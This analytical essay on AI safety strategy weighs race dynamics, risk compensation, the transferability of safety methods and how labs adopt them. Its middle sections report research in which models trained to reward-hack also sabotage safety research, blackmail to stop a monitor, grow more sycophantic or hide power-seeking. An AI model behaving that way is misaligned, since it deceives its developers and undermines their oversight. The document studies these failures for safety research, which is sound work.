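Some people worry that safety methods will leave careful companies behind. Without regulation, they argue, careful companies will adopt each new safeguard and slow down, while reckless ones will ignore it. The gap will keep growing, because a company with a better AI attracts more investment and can use that AI in its own research. A reckless company will eventually lead, and the most powerful AI will be more dangerous than it would have been without the safety research.

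The argument is right that adoption would be uneven, at least for methods that do not improve the product, and it's hard to deny that reckless companies are more dangerous than careful ones. It is much less certain how large a handicap the careful companies would face. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race between AI labs. In its model, a lab that halves the computing power it spends on capability research finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because doubling computing power less than doubles progress, and because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing. By the same formula, a lab that gives up a fifth of its research computing finishes about 1.3 months late. If its two rivals do not slow down, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33% to 31%.

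The model leaves out the investors and customers that a slower lab might lose, so the real handicap could be larger. But it would have to be very large to make safety methods harmful overall. Suppose two companies are racing and only the first AI finished matters. The careful company's AI carries an 8% risk and the reckless company's carries 10%. If each is equally likely to win, the total risk is 9%. If the careful company then adopts a method that cuts its own risk to 2% but delays it enough to cut its chance of winning to 40%, the total risk falls to 6.8% (0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10%). The total would exceed 9% only if the careful company's chance of winning fell below 12.5%.

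A safety method that is quick to install is unlikely to make a company lose its lead, but one that takes six months could if the leaders are only weeks apart. This risk is therefore a good reason to make methods quicker to install and to require them by law, but a poor reason to withhold them.

### One method with one flaw

If every project adopts the same control method, a flaw in that method could affect them all. Bostrom warns that AIs made from the same template might share a control flaw, and that openness makes such uniformity more likely.

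Whether uniformity is dangerous depends on how many AIs have to fail before there is a catastrophe. Suppose five projects use methods that each have an independent chance *f* of containing a fatal flaw. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *f*)⁵, and the chance that all five fail is *f*⁵. If they share one method, both chances equal *f*. For an invented *f* of 8%, the figures are:

| What it takes to cause a catastrophe | Five independent methods | One shared method |
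|---|---|---|
| At least one AI fails | 34% | 8% |
| At least three AIs fail | 0.5% | 8% |
| All five AIs fail | 0.0003% | 8% |

If a single escaped AI can destroy everyone, all the projects should use the best safety method available, because using five different methods creates five chances for one to fail. If the remaining AIs can contain one that escapes, variety makes people much safer, because a flaw in a shared method could affect all the AIs at once. People who count on good AIs to stop bad ones should therefore worry most about a shared flaw. Bostrom doubts that a variety of AIs would protect people anyway. He points out that the existence of many competing humans did little to protect other hominid species.

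Adopters could get some of both benefits by adding the shared method to their own safeguards instead of replacing them. If a company's own safeguard would independently catch 80% of the failures that the shared method lets through, the 8% risk falls to 1.6%. But a company that feels safer than it is might switch that safeguard off to save money. A method that many companies use also gets more scrutiny, so someone may find the flaw sooner.

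### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that race to build the first AI and can finish sooner by skimping on safety. In one version, two teams know each other's abilities. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Its score is its skill minus *cs*, where *c* is the amount that full safety would lower the score, and the team with the higher score wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and the other team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

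Suppose the stronger team leads by Δ in skill and chooses safety *s*. If the weaker team lets it win, the weaker team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the weaker team has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ/*c*, and that is also what it can then expect from winning. It will let the stronger team win as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ/*c*, which simplifies to

*s* ≤ Δ/(*ce*).

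The stronger team chooses the highest safety that doesn't tempt its rival to overtake, so the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/(*ce*), where Δ is its lead, *c* is the cost of safety and *e* is the enmity between the teams. The risk is zero if the lead is large enough. With a lead of 0.3, a cost of 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the risk is 70%. If a shared method halves the cost of safety, the risk falls to 40%. But if publishing the method also halves the lead, the risk is 70% again. In this model, sharing safety knowledge raises the total risk if it shortens the lead by a larger proportion than it lowers the cost.

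In the formula, halving enmity (*e*) lowers the risk as much as halving the cost does, which supports Bostrom's suggestion that developers share the gains. *Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and greater enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also finds that the danger grows when teams know more about each other.

Later models qualify that last finding. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that information about rivals has two opposing effects, because states may discover that they are far apart or close, and that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. *Information in risky technology races* recommends that, if the losers of a race can also cause a disaster, policymakers pay more attention to the most capable developers,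 for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. It also warns readers not to rely too much on any one model.

A safe project that shared capability along with safety might help a weaker rival catch up and so add another dangerous user of the technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. It finds that if the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

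### When developers spend safety on speed

In the model of Trager, Bova and colleagues (*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, 2022), companies trade safety against performance, and competition between them can leave the AI they deploy just as risky after a safety breakthrough as before it. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a future in which this happens.

A small calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose that a developer's risk of catastrophe is *kv*, where *v* is its speed and *k* is the danger at each unit of speed, and that it would lose *L* in a catastrophe. Suppose too that every doubling of speed is worth the same to it, so that its gain from speed is *a* ln *v* for some constant *a*. The developer chooses *v* to maximise

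*a* ln *v* − *Lkv*.

The best speed is *v* = *a*/(*Lk*), so the risk *kv* is *a*/*L*, which doesn't depend on the danger *k*. If a shared method halves *k*, the developer doubles its speed and the risk stays the same. If each doubling of speed is worth more than the one before, perhaps because only the fastest company wins a large prize, the developer more than doubles its speed and the risk rises. If each doubling is worth less, the developer less than doubles its speed and some of the safety gain remains.

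If a method halves the danger, developers would have to double their speed to cancel the benefit entirely. They may be unable to, because chips, electricity and the time that experiments take all limit how fast a company can go. If a company's speed rises by only 50%, the risk still falls by a quarter.

A race with a single prize can produce a more abrupt change. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) builds on an earlier model in which developers either follow safety precautions or ignore them and go *s* times as fast. Ignoring precautions throughout leads to a disaster with probability *p*, in which the developers who took the risk lose everything they have gained. If the final prize matters much more than sales along the way, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But unsafe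 development spreads through the population unless *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), because a lone unsafe developer takes the whole prize.

If unsafe developers go 50% faster, these limits are 33% and 78%. Suppose a shared method lowers *p* from 85% to 50%. In the model, developers take every precaution at 85% because the risk is so high, but at 50% they prefer to skip the precautions, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%. Competition has produced the dangerous valley again. Lowering the safety tax gives only limited help, because even if unsafe developers go just 10% faster, the limits are 9% and 70%.

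The abrupt change depends on assumptions that favour the sceptics. In this model, precautions remove all danger, and a developer that finishes slightly later wins nothing. Cimpeanu and colleagues find much less unsafe behaviour when some developers have far more connections than others, as is the case among real companies. They suggest that regulators could then influence the whole industry through a few participants.

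### How much of the gain speed takes back

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the response. In its model, three identical labs start with an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and work toward one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

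Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger, added up over the whole period) by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of one half, the lab demands a reduction of about 8.3% for each month of delay. A rule that sets the same pace for every lab would justify a month of delay for a reduction of just 0.25%, because it takes all the danger into account and one of the labs wins the prize anyway.

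The main scenario assumes that the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model then calculates that under the common rule the labs would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

If safety research becomes more productive, each lab has less danger left to avoid by waiting, so it speeds up:

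| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep their old research share | Risk after labs respond | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 75.0% | 75.0% | None |
| 25% higher | 63.0% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 51.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| Twice as high | 31.6% | 44.0% | 29% |

Risk compensation by the labs removes roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit, which is much too little to cancel a good safety method. Making the labs spend more on safety has a similar result. If every lab raises its share of computing for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs take computing from their customers to raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls to 53.6%. With the same spending under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%. Safety methods therefore work much better with limits on speed than alone.

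One careful lab can't replace a common rule on speed by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction in risk is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

The model's conclusion about openness looks like the opposite of Bostrom's. If every lab published all its capability findings at once, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research added. The two views differ mainly in their assumptions. Bostrom expects that someone can still win an open race by moving a little faster or taking less care, whereas nobody can win under the model's ideal openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research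 private. A safe project that publishes alone is closer to Bostrom's case, since its rivals can use its findings and keep their own secret.

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. If the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the difference between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The labs in the model are also identical and understand the danger perfectly. Labs that underestimate it would compensate less, as in the valley case, but they would also start out faster.

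### An experiment with 338 people

In models, people respond to risk and competition in a calculated way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether real people do so in an online experiment with 338 participants. Participants played in pairs, each as a company that chose between safe and unsafe development every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round, and the company that had gone furthest won 100 units of the game's currency.

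The winner could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by its group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group that had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han originally planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and they expected people to be more careful when the maximum was higher. They found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added the 10% group. People in that group were somewhat more likely to make an unsafe choice after the first round, but the difference was not significant.

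People responded more to their opponents. By one estimate, when two players were level and one had just chosen safe development, that player's odds of choosing unsafe development in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe rather than safe development. When both had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered those odds by about a quarter. The effect of being ahead is less certain, because it was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also disappeared among players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves.

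These results fit poorly with a simple theory of risk compensation. If people took more risks whenever the expected loss from doing so fell, the 60% group should have behaved more recklessly than the 90% group. The experiment suggests instead that a shared safety method would change behaviour mainly by changing who is ahead and what rivals see each other do. Companies could then abandon a method that slowed them down, while seeing one company adopt a method might encourage others to be careful.

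The evidence is weak, however. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analyses behind the findings about opponents, and they warn that the associations may not be causal. The participants risked only their own small earnings and could not harm anyone else. The experiment therefore leaves out the main reason to worry about AI developers, which is that a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

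### The break-even

The side effects would have to be large to cancel the benefit of a good method. Suppose that adoption cuts a project's accident risk from 10% to 2%. Some new danger *x*, independent of the remaining accident risk, would bring the project back to 10% if

1 − 0.98(1 − *x*) = 0.10,

which makes *x* about 8.2%. Added speed, misuse and new entrants would together have to put back about eight percentage points for every project that adopts.

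To cancel the gain from shared safety, speed alone would have to multiply the remaining accident risk by five. The project would have to go five times as fast if risk rises in proportion to speed, or 2.2 times as fast if it rises with the square of speed. The response in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is much smaller. If developers' response cancelled 26% to 34% of an eight-point reduction in accident risk, that risk would end up between 4.1% and 4.7%.

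Misuse would then have to add about another six points. That seems unlikely for an ordinary company, because its AI would probably become better at refusing harmful customers. It is quite possible for a developer that wants to use its AI to seize power, and the safe project can't offset that added risk by improving its method.

New entrants can raise the total risk without making any single project more dangerous. In the five-project calculation, the total falls from 34% to 8% when the other four projects adopt the method. About seventeen new entrants that also adopt it, with a risk of 2% each, would bring the total back to 34%. If the new entrants ignore the method and have a risk of 10% each, three would bring the total to 33% and four to 39%.

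Moderate side effects can also add up. Suppose that extra speed raises each adopter's accident risk from 2% to 4.5%, and that misuse adds an independent 2%. Each adopter's risk is then about 6.4%, still well below 10%, and the total risk from all four is 23%. If the method also draws three more projects into AI, each with the same risk, the total reaches 37%, higher than if nobody had adopted it.

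## Whether a method carries over, and what it costs the adopter

The five-project calculations assume that a method made for the safe project's AI cuts each adopter's risk from 10% to 2%. If the method achieves only half that reduction on other companies' AIs, each adopter's risk is 6%, and the total risk from four adopters is 22% instead of 8%. The case for publishing therefore depends on whether methods work on other companies' AIs and what they cost the adopter.

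### What ties a solution to its inventor

A solution may work only on models designed like the safe project's own. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a safety adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model. To make one, researchers take a safe model, slightly damage the safety of a copy, and train the adapter on the difference between the two. Developers can then attach it to models they have trained for particular tasks, adjusting only one number per layer. This takes very little effort, but it works only on models with a compatible design. A rival with a different design would have to make its own adapter, and it has no safe version of its own model to start from.

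Training data can be just as hard to transfer, because many methods use examples that the model itself wrote. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the full paper on the repair experiments described earlier, reports that 74% of the methods the agents proposed drew on the target model's own outputs. A rival would have to generate new examples and check them for problems. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B, a small model from Meta, and the finished model sometimes repeated its closing sentence over and over because many of the revised answers in the training data contained repeated emojis. A larger model might have coped with the emojis, so a rival using a recipe written for one would find no instruction to remove them.

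How much computing a rival needs depends on whether it can reuse a method or has to search for a new one. At the scale of the repair experiments, a rival would need half an hour on one chip if the winning method worked on its model, and about 75 hours if it had to repeat all of the roughly 150 attempts. Both figures would be far larger for a frontier model.

The inventors also know things they never wrote down, such as which of several similar instructions worked, or which warning signs they learned to ignore. A rival can rediscover these by trial and error or hire someone who knows them. Finally, the rival has to rebuild some of the tests. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need adjusting for each model, because tasks that are hard for a weak model become too easy for a stronger one.

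### A cheap remedy on other models

Inoculation prompting, one of the cheapest safety methods of recent years, adds a sentence or two to the instructions a model sees during training. It addresses a side effect of reward hacking, in which a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them by cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models that learn to cheat can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, for instance by sabotaging safety research. They also found that if the training instructions say cheating is acceptable in this case, the model still learns to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly does not appear.

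Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than the one that had trouble with emojis. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. They scored its misbehaviour on ten measures, including whether it would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Without the remedy, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 (higher is worse). With it, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat, so the remedy kept nearly all of its benefit.

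Other attempts had mixed results. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reproduced the effect on GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen-2.5-32B, but Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit on the models it used. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculation reduced misaligned answers only from 11% to 6%. A different wording reduced them to 2% in ordinary use, but the rate rose to 13% when researchers put certain instructions in front of the questions. A rival that tested the model only in ordinary use would think it had removed four-fifths of the problem and would miss the misalignment that those instructions bring out. A short published recipe could easily leave out know-how such as the choice of wording.

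Jose and Stastny also tried to build in the protection beforehand, so that it would survive later training by someone else. This would be ideal for the safe project, which cannot control how its rivals train their models. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The training worked by every test of belief. The model described reward hacking favorably, applied the idea in related situations and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models with no protection.

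The same idea therefore helped when given as an instruction but did harm when used as training data. A rival who used the documents and checked only the model's stated beliefs would have made its AI more dangerous and concluded that it was safer. Such documents did work when Jose and Stastny used them to link cheating with particular ethical views, a connection the model had not made before. Later training then brought out those views as intended. They think the technique works poorly when it has to override a connection the model has already learned, and they limit their conclusions to the scale they tested.

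### When one fault improves and another gets worse

A method that carries over can also have the wrong effect if the adopter's model has different faults from the inventor's. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers when someone rephrases or repeats a question. It is popular because it needs few human labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven versions of it on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained particular faults into the models, then measured whether consistency training reduced those faults.

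Two versions reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, and two reduced the wider misbehaviour that can follow from narrow training in about 75% of runs. But all seven usually made sycophancy worse, and none reduced it in more than 42% of runs. Africa and Mani suspect that consistency removes faults that appear only under some wordings and strengthens faults that appear under all of them.

They also derive a rule for methods that generate several answers and train the model on the highest-scoring one. Such a method makes a fault worse if answers with higher scores are more likely to show it. Suppose a model gives a sycophantic answer with probability *m*, and picks the answer it is most confident about from *k* attempts. If it is always more confident in its sycophantic answers, the chance of picking one is

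1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*,

and if it is always less confident in them, the chance is *m*^*k*. With *m* at 40% and three attempts, the chance rises to 78% in the first case and falls to 6% in the second. Real models are less extreme, and Africa and Mani found that much of the improvement in the other faults came simply from training on the model's own answers, however these were chosen. The selection of answers did contribute to the increase in sycophancy. A rival can estimate the link between confidence and sycophancy in its own model before it adopts such a method, which is much cheaper than discovering the problem afterwards.

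Tests of constitutional AI on small models show similar differences between model families. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) had models criticise and revise their own harmful answers. Llama-based models removed much of the harm, but Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to detect it, and some of their criticisms suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. So a method that relies on the model's own judgement carries over only to models whose judgement is good enough.

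### Reading another model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's internal activity. A probe for deception would be very valuable to a rival project, but it may not work on the rival's model, because each model represents concepts in its own way. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) moved probes for five concepts from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, a model from another company. It measured the chance that a probe would rank a random example of the concept above a random counterexample, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

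On the new model, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.97. The probe for sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative, scored 0.972, compared with 0.975 on the original model. But a probe that scores 0.67 ranks the wrong example higher a third of the time, so it would be little use for catching a rare act of deception.

To translate between the models, the researchers ran about 21,000 texts through both and matched the resulting activity, without needing anyone to label examples for the second model. In a trial with the larger Qwen-14B, using about fifteen times as much data raised the average score from 0.763 to 0.873. So a rival could reuse most of the human effort behind a probe, but somebody would need access to the internal activity of both companies' models.

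### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models that anyone can download, whereas a rival at the frontier would use much larger ones. Chen and colleagues' best methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, but these were still far smaller than frontier models. The agents also had to optimise several benchmarks at once, because the result did not generalise when they optimised only one.

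An earlier trial attempted a larger change, from small models to a production model, and the method did not carry over. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. They were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between the weak model and a perfectly trained strong one. On two small Qwen models, human researchers had closed 23% of the gap, and the agents closed 97%. The agents' best method also closed 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, which they had not worked on. But when Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. The Decoder puts the gain at 0.5 points.

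Anthropic tried only one method there and scored it in a simple way, so the failure does not prove that such methods can't move to frontier models. But Anthropic thinks its agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, and a method that depends on those peculiarities would not carry over.

Searching again on the new model seems to work better than reusing a method found on another model. Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the agents reduced all ten failures together. The agent that worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 also searched for its own solution instead of borrowing one from the small models. A procedure for finding methods may therefore carry over better than the methods it finds. If so, the safe project should publish the procedure and its tests, and each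 adopter would have to run its own search.

The protection may also not last as the adopter keeps training its model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models from 13 families and found that training after the first stage and distillation from another model may systematically weaken safety. Jose and Stastny cite work by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of alignment training midway through a model's development often did not survive later stages. An adopter may have to repeat the safety work, or at least the tests, with every major update.

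### What adopters pay

Installing a method can take very little computing. The winning solution for the early Opus 4.8 used about 2,400 training examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets. Published methods for open models used far more, about 300,000 comparisons between answers for Tülu 3 and over 1.4 million for Llama 2-Chat. This comparison overstates the new solution's advantage, because that solution addressed only ten failures on a model that had already had some safety training. Monitoring an AI after training takes more computing, because the monitoring has to run whenever the AI does. OpenAI's expanded monitoring, for example, adds 20% to the computing it covers.

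Safety training can also make a model less helpful, usually because it refuses too much. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, constitutional AI reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama 3-8B by 40.8%, but it also reduced the model's helpfulness score by 9.8%. A loss that large would put off customers. In more recent trials on larger models and on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model refuse more harmless requests.

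Researchers disagree about how to measure lost performance. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or

tax = max(0, *J*(before) − *J*(after)),

where *J* is the average score on reasoning tasks. The tax is zero if the score stays the same or rises. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts how complicated a method is to install. Its own method adds synthetic text to the data that a model learns from at the start, which needs no new algorithms and has only a marginal effect on general ability. But a company whose model is already finished could not use it until it trained the next one, and neither definition includes that wait.

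Several studies have found that safety training impairs the reasoning of models that work through problems step by step. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists some of these studies, along with attempts to reduce the loss, for example by training on shorter chains of reasoning or by leaving unchanged the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that studies of this loss measure quite different things. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and says there is no reason to assume that a loss is unavoidable.

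Claims that a method doesn't reduce performance also need care. On their three ability tests, Chen and colleagues disqualified a method only if the new model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. Suppose, for illustration, that a test has 500 questions and the original model answers 80% correctly. Its interval would extend about 3.5 points either side, and the new model's would be slightly wider, so the new model could score seven points lower and still pass. A commercial developer would notice a loss of that size, and would also care about abilities that the three tests don't cover.

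Few studies measure how much adopting a method delays a project. The agent that worked on Opus 4.8 needed only about 60 hours, which is encouraging, but it already had the tests and training systems it needed. A rival would first have to build them, and would then want time to check whether the method had broken anything.

### When safety pays for itself

Some people argue that the alignment tax is often negative, meaning that alignment makes an AI more capable or useful. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they expect other safety methods to spread for commercial reasons too. If they are right, other projects will need little persuasion to adopt the safe project's methods.

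Jose and Stastny's experiment shows when this is likely to be true. Besides inoculation, they tried repairing the tests so that the model could not cheat. Models trained this way did not learn to cheat or develop the wider misbehaviour. A company would want this repair even if it cared nothing about catastrophe, because customers pay for code that works. Inoculation takes almost no effort and also prevented the wider misbehaviour, but the model still cheated in nearly every case, which leaves the customer with a worse product. Repairing the tests has the commercial benefit but takes more work, because a developer has to find every flaw in them.

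For the failures that matter most, the evidence for a small tax is stronger than the evidence for a negative one. Power-seeking was among the ten failures that Chen and colleagues' agents reduced without a detectable loss on the three ability tests. This suggests that reducing measurable power-seeking takes away little of a model's ability, but not that it makes the model more useful. Customers would not notice the removal of a well-hidden tendency, so removing it would win no sales, and the methods that might find such a tendency, such as probes, monitors and long audits, add to a company's costs.

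Companies can also adopt a method for its commercial benefits even though it makes safety worse. Africa and Mani note that the developers of several well-known models already use forms of consistency training to improve answers. Such a method could improve a model's answers but also make it more sycophantic, and customers may not complain about an AI that agrees with them.

### Ten per cent of a four-month lead

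Karnofsky supposes that safe AI takes about 10% more effort than dangerous AI. If a company needs twelve months to develop a model and the extra effort all takes extra time, the model arrives 1.2 months, or about five weeks, late. A company four months ahead of a hold-out would lose 30% of its lead.

The four-month figure is a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. It is the average time by which the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models since January. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better on a measure that combines many benchmarks. The lag grew to six months when the open-weight model had to score higher than the closed one, rather than just be statistically hard to tell apart from it.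 Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models.

This figure compares open models with closed ones. It doesn't measure any particular company's lead over a hold-out, since a closed developer can be as reckless as an open one. It is based on release dates, so it doesn't show how far ahead a company's unreleased models are. It is also an average over many skills. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026. The lag also doesn't measure how safe the models are, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards.

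The leading closed companies are closer together. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released eight weeks earlier. The scores are uncertain, so this is only a rough guide to the gap, but the same delay would matter much more there:

| Basis for the lead | Length | Share lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 weeks | 65% |
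| Open-weight lag, main estimate | 4 months | 30% |
| Open-weight lag, stricter comparison | 6 months | 20% |
| Open-weight lag in cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 17–20% |

A company that uses the method on every model loses another five weeks each time. After three models it is 3.6 months behind where it would have been, and has used up 90% of a four-month lead. It loses no ground to rivals that adopt the same method with the same delay, so the delay is most damaging when the nearest competitor has not adopted the method.

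Extra effort doesn't have to take extra time, though. If the company can hire more people and run the safety work alongside the rest of development, a 10% tax raises its spending but hardly shortens its lead. The delay comes from work that has to wait for a finished model, such as the final tests and any repairs they lead to. Automated repair that takes 60 hours would use up about 2% of a four-month lead. So a safe project that wants others to adopt its method should focus on shortening the steps that can't run in parallel, even if that makes the method more expensive.

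### A test that would settle the matter

Researchers could test whether a method carries over before anyone has a complete solution to the control problem. An independent body would choose perhaps six frontier models with different designs and training data, all from companies that had no part in developing the method. It would train a dangerous fault into copies of each model, such as a tendency to seek power when nobody seems to be watching. Each company's engineers, with only the published instructions to help them, would apply the method to one copy and give another the same amount of ordinary training, so that the body could separate the method's effect from that of longer training.

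The body would then examine both copies with tests that neither the inventors nor the adopters had seen, and repeat them after several months of commercial training. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take around 30,000 independent trials without a failure, because *n* such trials show only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. The trials also have to be realistic enough that the model cannot tell them from ordinary work. Because a planted fault may be easier to remove than one that arises by itself, the body should also include any natural faults it can find.

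For each company, the test would record the added computing, the harmless requests refused, the performance lost and the weeks of delay. Publication would look much more promising if the method removed most of the fault from all six models, still worked after commercial training, and delayed each company by no more than a few days. If the method worked only on models like the inventor's, or only when the inventor's staff helped, the safe project would have to do much more than publish instructions.

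## Whether rivals adopt what they are offered

A method that works on a rival's model lowers the risk only if the rival installs it and keeps it running. No project has yet had a solution to the control problem to offer, but AI companies have been copying, ignoring and abandoning one another's safety measures since 2023. The safe project can rely largely on publishing if companies copy a competitor's measures voluntarily, but it will need allies outside the industry if they act only under pressure from governments or the public.

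### The spread of frontier safety policies

The longest record of adoption is for frontier safety policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Sixteen companies agreed in Seoul to test their models for severe risks and take the necessary precautions. METR's updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists four more signatories and twelve published policies. Two companies therefore followed Anthropic in the eight months before the summit and nine more in the nineteen months after it, so the monthly rate roughly doubled.

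Imitation probably explains much of the early adoption, although the British government had also asked leading companies for their safety policies in the autumn of 2023. Outside pressure explains more of the later adoption. Governments collected the signatures in Seoul, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the twelve policies, notes that new laws increasingly include them in reporting requirements. California, for example, now requires large developers to publish a safety policy.

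Even so, at least eight of the twenty signatories had published no policy by December 2025. Mistral and Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) signed in Seoul and still had not published a full framework by mid-2026.

A policy costs little to write, but it can contain expensive promises. METR's comparison lists what the twelve policies include:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
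| Oversight of how the company applies the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds of dangerous capability | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Almost as many companies have promised to halt as have made cheaper promises. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had conditions for halting both deployment and development. But a company spends nothing when it promises to halt, and it may hope it will never have to keep the promise. The rarest promise is to do a kind of testing that takes mainly staff time. Fewer companies may promise it because a company that tests harder is more likely to find that its model has crossed a threshold and needs the other safeguards.

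An international scientific review found that companies' implementation of their policies can be mixed and that outsiders have difficulty verifying it, according to a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *Second key update*.

Safeguards against biological misuse have spread among AI companies, but their quality varies. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, four rival companies all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they had responded with safeguards against misuse and theft. According to the post, Anthropic's security would be adequate if its claims are true, but xAI's claims about its safeguards are dubious because its model answered direct requests about making a nerve agent. A company can adopt a measure in name only, and competitors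 or customers may not notice until somebody tests it.

### OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's public models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports. Each used its own tests for problems such as sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. The exercise took some staff time and caused both companies a little embarrassment, but neither had to delay a product or let the other into its offices.

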